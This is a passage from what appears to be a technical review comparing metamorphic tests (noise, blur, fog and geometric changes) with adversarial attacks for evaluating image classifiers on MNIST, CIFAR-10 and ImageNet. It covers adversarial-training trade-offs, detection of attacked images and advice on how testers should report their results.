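| | Rotate | 92% | 93% |
| | Translate | 57% | 56% |
| Added or altered lines | Zigzag | 86% | 96% |
| | Canny edges | 72% | 78% |

The two networks performed almost identically on the four geometric changes, although one made less than half as many errors under the L2 attack. A tester who relied on rotated and shifted digits would have missed that improvement. A ceiling effect can't explain the similar results, because accuracy on translated digits had plenty of room to improve.

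Results on noisy and blurred images changed in the right direction, but only by one to three points, because the ordinary network already handled these images well.

Fog alone accounts for about half of the gain in average MNIST-C accuracy, but the ImageNet results don't support using it as a test of attack resistance. On those photographs, noise training improved attack resistance but lowered accuracy on foggy images from 46% to 44% and left it at 39% for reduced contrast. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points on the four kinds of blur and roughly doubled on the three kinds of noise. In these experiments, accuracy on noisy and blurred images improved along with attack resistance on both datasets, while accuracy on foggy images did so only on digits.

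Fog results also vary widely between ordinary digit networks. Rusak and colleagues list three, with clean accuracies between 98.8% and 99.5%, that classified 23%, 50% and 79% of the foggy digits correctly. Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network classified about 92% correctly. The improvement from 50% to 91% after noise training is therefore smaller than the range among networks without noise training. Rusak and colleagues report attack results for only one of their three ordinary networks, so it is unknown whether the ones that handle fog well are harder to attack.

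## Whether training against attacks reduces errors on degraded images

Rusak and colleagues found that training on noise made networks somewhat harder to attack. If misrecognitions and adversarial examples share a cause that training can remove, adversarial training should also reduce errors on noisy, blurred or foggy images. Laugros and colleagues found that it helped with some degradations and hurt with others, and that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On digits, the losses outweigh the gains. On photographs, the result depends on the training budget, the dataset and the choice of degradations.

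### Digit classifiers

Rusak and colleagues made the fairest comparison on MNIST-C, because they paired each defended network with an ordinary one of the same architecture. They tested the network from Mądry and colleagues, a network trained for provable robustness, and a network trained against L2 attacks. Each cell shows the ordinary network's accuracy, then the defended network's:

| Degradation | Mądry and colleagues (L-infinity) | Provable robustness | L2 attacks |
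|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 88% → 27% | 34% → 11% | 95% → 72% |
| Stripe | 88% → 40% | 41% → 20% | 89% → 92% |
| Impulse noise | 96% → 55% | 91% → 65% | 96% → 97% |
| Dotted line | 96% → 78% | 96% → 89% | 98% → 98% |
| Zigzag | 86% → 74% | 80% → 61% | 90% → 91% |
| Scale | 95% → 88% | 80% → 87% | 96% → 91% |
| Translate | 57% → 53% | 45% → 40% | 61% → 55% |
| Fog | 50% → 63% | 23% → 25% | 79% → 64% |
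| Canny edges | 72% → 84% | 63% → 68% | 63% → 66% |
| Average of the other six | 96% → 95% | 94% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Average of all 15 | 86.9% → 75.6% | 74.3% → 68.6% | 89.8% → 87.0% |

All three defended networks did worse overall than their ordinary partners, but the losses were concentrated in a few degradations. Brightness and fog account for about 90% of the L2-trained network's net loss. Average accuracy on the other six degradations, which include rotation, shot noise and both kinds of blur, hardly changed in any of the pairs. Accuracy on Canny edges improved in all three.

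Mu and Gilmer found larger losses. Their three adversarially trained networks misclassified 20% to 22% of the degraded digits, compared with 9.3% for their ordinary network. The ordinary network has a different architecture, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap. Still, the pattern is similar. Accuracy fell from 97% to between 10% and 45% on brightened digits and from 95% to between 50% and 57% on impulse noise, but rose from 67% to at least 80% on Canny edges.

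Ordinary networks vary so much on fog that the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. A network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method classified 65% of the foggy digits correctly in one paper and 63% in the other. Both scores are far worse than that of Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network but better than that of the ordinary network in the table.

Mu and Gilmer also tested two classifiers that resist attacks through their design instead of adversarial training. ABS, the classifier from Schott and colleagues that models how each digit looks, misclassified 19% of the degraded digits. A capsule network, which groups its neurons to represent parts of an image, misclassified 24%. The two had quite different weaknesses, with ABS classifying 98% of the brightened digits correctly and the capsule network only 20%. Both did badly on digits with the stripe, classifying 24% and 30% correctly.

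Ford and colleagues used random changes from outside MNIST-C to test the Mądry network against an ordinary one:

| Random change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise (s = 0.3) | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise (scattered altered pixels) | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise limited to the 100 main directions in which digits vary | 63.3% | 47.1% |
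| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Adversarial training multiplied the error rate under Gaussian noise by seven. This is the most surprising result, because geometry links such errors to adversarial distance.

### Is thresholding to blame?

Ford and colleagues and Mu and Gilmer both suspect that Mądry and colleagues' network makes errors on degraded images because it learned to threshold pixels. Thresholding removes small changes to black or white pixels, but it can magnify larger ones. If a network rounds every pixel to black or white at 0.5, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 turns about 5% of black pixels fully white. Brightening the image could push the whole background past the threshold, making the digit disappear.

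Thresholding doesn't explain all the losses, though. Impulse noise and the stripe mostly push pixels to the ends of the range, and rounding doesn't make those changes bigger. The losses there fit better with Schott and colleagues' finding that this network is unusually easy to fool by changing a few pixels. Training against small changes to every pixel seems to have left it more sensitive to large changes in a few.

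The L2-trained network gives some indirect support to both explanations. Rounding does little to stop L2 attacks, so training against them was less likely to teach the network to round, and the network kept 97% accuracy on impulse noise and 92% on the stripe. But the networks also differ in architecture and training method, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

None of the three papers tested the thresholding explanation directly on degraded digits. An easy test would be to add a rounding step to an ordinary network and run MNIST-C again. If brightness and Gaussian noise caused the same failures without adversarial training, thresholding would be enough to explain them. The papers also used existing defended networks without varying the training budget. A budget of 0.3 is very large, and experiments on photographs suggest that the size of the budget could matter a lot.

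### Gains on CIFAR-10, losses on ImageNet

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while Rusak and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C by about ten points for two different networks. The table shows nine of the degradations and the overall averages, again with the ordinary network first:

| Degradation | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, ResNet-152 |
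|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59% → 83% | 27% → 19% | 34% → 34% |
| Impulse noise | 53% → 69% | 24% → 12% | 30% → 25% |
| Glass blur | 51% → 80% | 27% → 31% | 33% → 32% |
| Defocus blur | 86% → 84% | 39% → 21% | 45% → 22% |
| Pixelation | 74% → 85% | 45% → 53% | 51% → 54% |
| JPEG compression | 77% → 85% | 53% → 56% | 61% → 58% |
| Brightness | 94% → 87% | 68% → 51% | 71% → 59% |
| Fog | 90% → 73% | 46% → 6% | 49% → 5% |
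| Reduced contrast | 92% → 77% | 39% → 8% | 43% → 9% |
| Average of all 15 | 76.3% → 80.9% | 39.2% → 29.1% | 45.0% → 35.0% |

The papers' results differ less than their averages suggest. Both found large losses in accuracy on fog and contrast, and gains on pixelation. The average gain on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from glass blur and three kinds of noise. Without those four, the ordinary network would be more accurate, at 83.4% versus 81.9%. On ImageNet, fog and contrast account for about half of each network's net loss. A benchmark with more noise and less fog would therefore make adversarial training look better on either dataset.

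Lower accuracy on unaltered photographs also explains much of the drop on ImageNet-C. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary one. On degraded photographs, the ordinary network's accuracy is 52% of its clean accuracy, and the adversarially trained network's is 48%. If that figure were 52% for both, the adversarially trained network would have scored 31.5% on ImageNet-C instead of 29.1%, so more than seven of the ten points lost are consistent with its lower clean accuracy. A metamorphic test counts only source images that the classifier gets right, so it would show a much smaller difference between these two networks.

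JPEG compression also complicates the comparison, because it adds its own changes to the published ImageNet-C images. Ford and colleagues found that one noise-trained network correctly classified 57% of photographs with the strongest Gaussian noise when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% of the published versions. CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem.

### Training against smaller attacks

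Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argue that earlier researchers used the wrong budgets, because they took published networks with budgets picked for resisting attacks, without adjusting them for degraded images. Kireev and his co-authors trained their own ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with an L-infinity budget of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual 8/255.

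They found the same rise and fall with L2 budgets:

| Degradation | No adversarial training | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 75.3% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
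| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Reduced contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Training with a budget of 0.1 helps even though nearly all the degradations in CIFAR-10-C move an image more than ten times that far. Kireev and colleagues suggest that, much as in Ford and colleagues' formula, pushing the boundary away from the nearest adversarial example also moves it away from typical noisy images. They attribute the decline at larger budgets to the loss of clean accuracy that comes with stronger adversarial training.

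Adversarial training lowered accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions at every perturbation budget tested, including the smallest. Choosing a better budget raises average accuracy across corruptions but doesn't prevent these two losses. The size of the change to the image can't explain them, because fog and brightness move CIFAR-10 images by similar L2 distances, yet fog reduces accuracy far more.

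The contrast losses may occur because reducing contrast brings all images closer together. If contrast falls to a tenth, two photographs that were 8 apart in L2 are only 0.8 apart. A network that has learned to keep its prediction the same for changes of up to 0.5 around each image could then have trouble distinguishing them. Fog also lowers contrast. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) classes fog as a low-frequency corruption because it changes brightness smoothly over large areas, and links errors on foggy images to networks that rely on large-scale patterns. Adversarial training might increase that reliance, but none of the experiments described here tested either explanation.

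Budget doesn't explain the whole disagreement, either. Ford and colleagues measured a gain of 4.6 points with a budget of 8/255, while Kireev and colleagues measured a loss of 0.7 points with the same budget. Kireev and colleagues mention that their architecture and training settings were different. The two groups also tested slightly different degradations. Ford and colleagues left out Gaussian noise and frost and included speckle noise and Gaussian blur.

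The distance measure matters less. With the best budget for each, L-infinity training reached 82.7% on CIFAR-10-C and L2 training reached 83.4%. A third version, which approximates a perceptual distance, reached 84.1%. A perceptual distance compares two images by the activations they produce in a network instead of by their pixels.

The dataset matters more. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training with the best L-infinity budget raised accuracy on degraded photographs only from 47.5% to 47.7%, and training with the best L2 budget raised it to 48.4%. Kireev and colleagues don't report how much these ImageNet figures vary between training runs, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. A small budget still avoids the large losses that Rusak and colleagues found, partly because accuracy on clean images hardly changes.

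Ordinary noise training did better on both datasets, reaching 85.0% and 55.2%, though the benchmarks include Gaussian noise, which gives it an advantage. It worked well only when half of the training images stayed clean. When every CIFAR-10 training image had noise, accuracy on degraded images was 80.5%. Gaussian noise with s = 0.05 nearly always has an L2 length close to 2.8 on these images, so a network trained only on this noise can adapt to changes of that length and handle shorter ones less well. Adversarial training didn't have this problem, and adding clean images to it brought no benefit.

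Papers from 2025 and 2026 use the same benchmarks but tend to address different questions. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares adversarially trained networks with each other on CIFAR-10-C, where its own method leads by 0.57 points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) also compares several ways of doing adversarial training. These comparisons can't show whether adversarial training is better than ordinary training. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial" to mean training on blur or noise, and its gains did not carry over to other families of degradation.

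The disagreement is therefore only partly settled. On CIFAR-10, training with a small attack budget clearly helps on average. It's still unclear whether any budget gives a worthwhile gain on large photographs, or whether a small budget would help on digits.

### A trade-off with a different kind of robustness

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training can make classifiers less reliable in new surroundings. They distinguish core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious features, which accompany it in the training data. In a photo of a water bird, for example, a lake in the background is a spurious feature.

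Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number Y from features X using weights θ. Within a budget ε, the worst attack produces the squared error

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The angle brackets mean the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The attack increases the error by ε times the size of the weights, where p determines how to measure that size. Adversarial training therefore favours models with small weights.

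When a spurious feature almost always has the same value as a core feature, a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each and make nearly the same predictions. An L2 attack (p = q = 2) adds ε to the error if all the weight is on the core feature, but only 0.71ε if the weight is split, because √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model to use the spurious feature. Against an L-infinity attack (q = 1), splitting the weight doesn't help, because the absolute weights add up to 1 either way. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on that feature alone gives nearly the same predictions and adds only ε/3. A model that uses the spurious feature in either of these ways will make larger errors once that feature stops tracking the core one.

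Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering every combination of two architectures, two distance measures and five perturbation budgets. The first benchmark replaces the background behind each object. They measured how much lower accuracy was when the new background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. This drop was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten L2-trained networks and five of the ten L-infinity ones. The second benchmark pastes birds onto land or water. The accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger than in ordinary networks for all ten L2-trained networks and six of the L-infinity ones. L2 training had the stronger effect, as the theory predicts.

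The "natural" changes that Moayeri and colleagues studied, however, aren't the ones that metamorphic tests of digits use. Blur and noise affect an object and its background together, which leaves the correlation between them intact. On ImageNet-C, they found no extra loss, because the 20 networks' accuracy was a roughly constant fraction of their clean accuracy. MNIST digits have plain black backgrounds, so a trade-off based on backgrounds has little bearing on them. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects, overlaps most with the metamorphic tests. The adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on it than their clean accuracy would predict, but ObjectNet changes rotation, viewpoint and background, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

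### Ranking defended classifiers by their failures

These results can also show how well a tester could rank classifiers that differ in adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues list nine CIFAR-10 networks with L2 training budgets from 0 to 1. If we assume that a larger budget makes a network harder to attack, we can calculate Kendall's τ between budget and accuracy on each degradation. A tester would want a value near 1, meaning that the networks with the fewest errors are the most resistant:

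| Degradation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.78 |
| Glass blur | 0.72 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.61 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.06 |
| Brightness | −1 |
| Fog | −1 |
| Reduced contrast | −1 |

Average accuracy on degraded images is practically useless for ranking these networks by robustness to attacks, and accuracy on foggy images ranks them in exactly the reverse order. The assumption that networks trained with larger attack budgets are more robust is reasonable but imperfect, because a network trained with a very large budget can do worse against small attacks than one trained with a moderate budget. Lower clean accuracy at large budgets also contributes to the negative values. This lower accuracy may explain most of the decline on brightened images, but probably not the much steeper declines on fog and contrast.

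Testing on noisy images can also reveal defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues tested six kinds of published ImageNet defence that had seemed to resist attacks only because they masked the gradient. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have suggested they were ineffective. On MNIST, however, the same test would have wrongly rejected Mądry and colleagues' network, which resists L-infinity attacks.

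It can also be a mistake to infer that a network is harder to attack because it is more accurate on degraded images. Rusak and colleagues note that Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported better accuracy on degraded photographs with a defence called adversarial logit pairing, but that other researchers later found it didn't make networks harder to attack.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduces errors both on adversarial examples and on images degraded by noise or some kinds of blur, so these errors could plausibly share a cause. That cause can't be the main one for foggy or low-contrast images, because errors on them become more common as training budgets grow. All these experiments compare whole networks, so they don't show whether the particular digits that fail under blur or noise are also the easiest to attack.

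## Choosing tests and reporting their results

No one has yet run both tests on the same digits, so testers have to choose which to run without knowing whether one can replace the other. Several studies compare testing tools on the same networks and give some idea of failure rates and the resources each tool needs, but none of them measures whether different tools find errors on the same images.

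### Five methods in theory, two in practice

*Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) compares metamorphic testing and adversarial attacks with three other methods. Differential testing gives several networks the same image and checks whether their outputs differ. Mutation testing deliberately damages copies of a network and checks whether the test images expose the damage. Combinatorial testing covers all pairs or triples of settings instead of every full combination.

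They subtitle the paper a comparative study, but they ran only metamorphic and mutation testing, both on MNIST, and reviewed the other three methods from the literature. They don't report how many faults each method found, how much the faults overlapped or what resources the tests required. They sensibly recommend pairing metamorphic testing with attacks, but they base this on what each method is meant to do rather than on measured faults.

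Even the two sets of results that they report aren't comparable. Shuffling a network's weights at a mutation ratio of 0.1 cut its accuracy to 66%, but those errors belong to the damaged copy and say nothing about faults in the original. The metamorphic results do concern a normally trained network, which classified 99.26% of the unaltered digits correctly. Here are some of its accuracies on altered digits, next to those of networks trained on digits with the same alteration:

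| Alteration and setting | Trained on unaltered digits | Trained on altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 30 | 96.23% | 99.20% |
| Rotation, 60 | 74.99% | 98.80% |
| Rotation, 90 | 57.04% | 98.45% |
| Shift, 0.1 | 93.02% | 99.16% |
| Shift, 0.2 | 56.11% | 98.64% |
| Shear, 45 | 91.63% | 98.92% |

Training on an alteration removed nearly all the failures that alteration had caused. A tester should therefore report which alterations the training data included, because a low failure rate on those is weak evidence of a low rate on others.

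Their tables for combined alterations seem to have two rows swapped. As printed, the network trained on unaltered digits got 99.32% right when the digits had both the mildest rotation and the mildest shift, which is better than with either alone. The row above has 87.33%, close to the 89.5% from multiplying the two separate accuracies. For the stronger pair (60 and 0.2), that row has 39.07%, and multiplying gives 42.1%. If the rows are swapped, multiplying gives a good but slightly high first estimate. Arif and colleagues report that their more careful method of predicting combinations needs 60% to 80% fewer classifications than testing every combination.

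### Attacks and degradations side by side

Mzoughi and colleagues provide the costs that Ahuja and colleagues leave out. They ran four tools on the same 1,000 correctly classified MNIST digits:

| Tool | What it does | Digits with at least one failure | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | Applies degradations, guided by network activity | 71.4% | 2.15 |
| DeepFault | Targets neurons that it links to errors | 1.0% | 0.18 |
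| AdvGAN | Trains a generator to make adversarial examples | 99.1% | 15.60 |
| SinVAD | Makes new digits with a generative model | 89.0% | 57.60 |

The times are rough because each tool's time is an average over only ten images. Any fixed cost, such as training a generator, would raise that average much more than it would in a large test. Results on digits also don't carry over to other images. DeepFault's result, for example, was 1% on MNIST but 90% on CIFAR-10.

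The number of DeepHunter's failures that AdvGAN also found is nearly worthless as evidence, because AdvGAN fooled the classifier on all but about nine of the 1,000 digits. Whichever nine those were, it must have succeeded on at least 98.7% of the digits that failed under DeepHunter and at least 96.9% of those that passed. The risk ratio must therefore be between 0.99 and 1.03, even if degradation failures predict adversarial distance perfectly. A large overlap between two tools is informative only if each tool also fails to cause errors on many images.

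The broadest recent comparison concerns image retrieval, in which a system must find stored images of the same category as a query image. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of alterations, from rotation and blur to the adversarial attacks FGSM and PGD, on two retrieval models and three image collections. Simulated weather, reduced resolution, shuffled patches and repainting in an artistic style caused the most failures. The researchers then ranked ten groups of alterations by a score weighted 40% on failures, 40% on realism and 20% on consistency, and adversarial attacks came ninth.

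That doesn't make attacks a weak test, because FGSM images got some of the lowest realism scores, which lowered the group's result. Each alteration was also tested at only one strength. FGSM caused more failures than PGD on average, although PGD is normally the stronger attack, so PGD may not have been working properly.

The failure counts may not mean the same thing in all three collections, which makes the averaged rankings doubtful. For each alteration, De Silva and colleagues added an altered copy of every image to the database and retrieved twice as many images. If the copies are almost identical to the originals, the odds of a failure should stay about the same. With a very slight colour change, the odds held steady on the industrial collection but fell to about a quarter on CIFAR-10 and less than a fifth on ImageNet. Two retrieval models are too few to show whether models that handle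 degradations better also resist attack.

*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) has a better layout to copy. It reports four scores for each network: accuracy on unaltered images, average accuracy over five degradations at three strengths, and average accuracy under FGSM and under PGD, each over budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Each score comes with its standard deviation over five training seeds. Separate scores let readers spot a network that does well on one test and badly on another. An average over budgets can still hide the budget at which accuracy collapses, so testers should also report accuracy at each budget.

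### Where to spend limited time

Skipping the attack saves very little time on a digit classifier. Testing ten alterations of each of 1,000 digits requires 10,000 classifications. A 100-step PGD attack on the same digits requires 100,000 gradient computations, each of which takes about as long as three classifications. The attack therefore takes about 30 times as much computation, but on a network this small it will still finish in minutes.

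Making the altered images can take longer. Wildandyawan and Nishi report an average of 1.49 seconds per image for their six alterations, but their total of about 42 minutes works out at 0.35 seconds per image. At these speeds, 10,000 images would take about one to four hours. Standard image libraries are much faster, so the slowest step is probably having people check whether the altered digits are still readable.

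The tester should run the attack first if anyone could gain from fooling the classifier. If the only concern is poor scans, the tester can skip the attack and use the time to test the kinds of degradation the scanner produces. Metamorphic tests are a more attractive substitute for the attack when the tester can't see inside the model. For example, one of the two retrieval models that De Silva and colleagues tested was a commercial service, so they had to estimate its gradients from its outputs.

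Some tests take a lot of work, such as printing an image and photographing it again, so it helps to know which images to test first. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) ranks correctly classified images by the average probability that the classifier assigns to the right class when software degrades them. Across 44 classifiers, the 20% of images with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures after mild recapture from a screen and 45% after mild recapture from a print. When images were ranked by confidence on the unaltered image instead, the figures were 58% and 36%.

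This is close to the missing experiment on digits, except that it uses recaptured photographs instead of attacks. It shows that a classifier's response to degradations can predict another kind of failure better than the classifier's confidence does. But a recaptured photograph is a degraded image, so these two kinds of failure are more alike than failures on blurred images and failures under a targeted attack.

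### Checking an image that may already be attacked

Testers can also use metamorphic relations after a classifier is deployed, to check whether an incoming image is adversarial. A network should give nearly the same answer when an ordinary photograph is slightly rotated, but an adversarial change may stop working once the rotation moves its pixels.

In *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, Mekala and colleagues (2019) tried this on ImageNet photographs in 15 categories, mostly ships, aircraft and military vehicles. Their network had 93% accuracy, and its training data included transformed images. They made adversarial copies of 1,000 photographs using FGSM with a budget of 0.01, then measured how much each transformation changed the network's confidence in its original label. Rotating the images by half a degree changed that confidence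 by an average of 0.5 percentage points for clean photographs and 33 points for adversarial ones.

The detector tries 60 strengths of one transformation. It flags an image if the change in confidence at any strength exceeds the clean average by more than 1.5 standard deviations. On 2,000 new images, the results were:

| Transformation | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images passed | Average |
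|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 79.3% | 97% | 88.15% |
| Shear | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Scaling | 85.3% | 100% | 92.65% |
| Translation | 93.7% | 100% | 96.85% |

The perfect scores on clean images are surprising. For one small shift, the threshold was a change of about 11 points, but at least one of the 1,000 clean photographs used to set it changed by 75 points. Each image also had 60 chances to be flagged, so a few false alarms on new photographs would be normal.

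The rotation check wrongly flags 3% of clean images, so if one image in 1,000 is adversarial, fewer than 3% of the flagged images will be adversarial. Mekala and colleagues used only one attack and left MNIST for future work. Detectors of this kind have failed against attackers who know about them, and Ahuja and colleagues note that attackers soon find a way round each new defence.

A detector should also not flag ordinary image degradations as adversarial. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) checks this for a different detector and reports 96.43% accuracy with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images. Fog or blur might give different results.

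Success at detecting attacked images doesn't show that metamorphic failures predict vulnerability, because the detector only has to separate attacked images from clean ones, not compare clean images with each other. It works best when the transformation hardly changes the classifier's output on clean images. If every clean digit kept its label and confidence when rotated, and every attacked digit lost them, the detector would be perfect. But all the clean digits would have the same metamorphic score, so the score couldn't be used to predict which of them were easiest to attack.

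### Many misrecognitions and no attack

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 source digits correctly but misclassifies 180 of them under at least one of 12 alterations. People look at one failing copy of each of 50 of these digits and read 46 as the original digit. These numbers, and those in the next two cases, are invented. The tester can write, "The network misclassified 18% of the source digits under at least one of these alterations, and people still read 46 of the 50 failing copies we checked as the original digit." The report should list the alterations and their strengths. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) similarly reports the number and share of failures that human assessors accept as valid.

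The tester can't report that these failures show the network is vulnerable to adversarial attack. The network probably is vulnerable, because almost every ordinary MNIST network is, but it would be just as likely to be vulnerable with only five failures. The tester can reasonably guess that the 180 digits are easier to attack than the rest, and attack them first if time is short, but the guess should stay out of the findings until someone has run the attacks.

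### Few misrecognitions and no attack

Suppose the tester makes one noisy copy of each of the 1,000 digits and the network misclassifies three. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 0.1% to 0.9%. The tester can write: "The network misclassified 3 of 1,000 digits with this noise, and its error rate on similar digits with the same noise is probably below 1%."

Calling the network "robust" overstates the result, because many readers will assume that the word includes resistance to attacks. Laugros and colleagues' network handled ten degradations well and still failed almost completely under attack. An unsupported claim does more harm here than in the previous case, because it could persuade someone that an attack isn't worth running. The report should state that nobody has attacked the network.

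Three failures may also mean that the noise was too weak. The tester should therefore repeat the test with stronger noise, as long as people can still read the digits, and report the results at each strength.

### Both tests with conflicting results

Finally, suppose the tester runs both tests on two networks:

| | Source digits misread after degradation | Median L2 distance to an adversarial example |
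|---|---|---|
| Network A | 4% | 0.9 |
| Network B | 11% | 1.5 |

Before reporting that the two tests rank A and B differently, the tester should rule out gradient masking, which could make B look harder to attack than it is. If B still needs larger changes after that check, the tester can write, "A handled these degradations better, and B needed larger changes before our attacks fooled it."

Calling either A or B more robust is wrong unless the sentence names the test. The tester also can't conclude from one pair of networks that misrecognitions fail to predict vulnerability. Even if Kendall's τ between misrecognition rates and vulnerability were 0.6 across a large collection of networks, the two measures would rank one pair in five in opposite orders, as they do with A and B. Within each network, the digits that fail could still be the easiest to attack, and the tester already has the results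 needed to check this.

Averaging the two rankings would produce a tie and hide a difference that matters when choosing between A and B. A is the better choice for reading old scanned forms that nobody has a reason to tamper with. B's larger distance matters more for reading the amounts on cheques, but the tester would still have to decide whether 1.5 is large enough.
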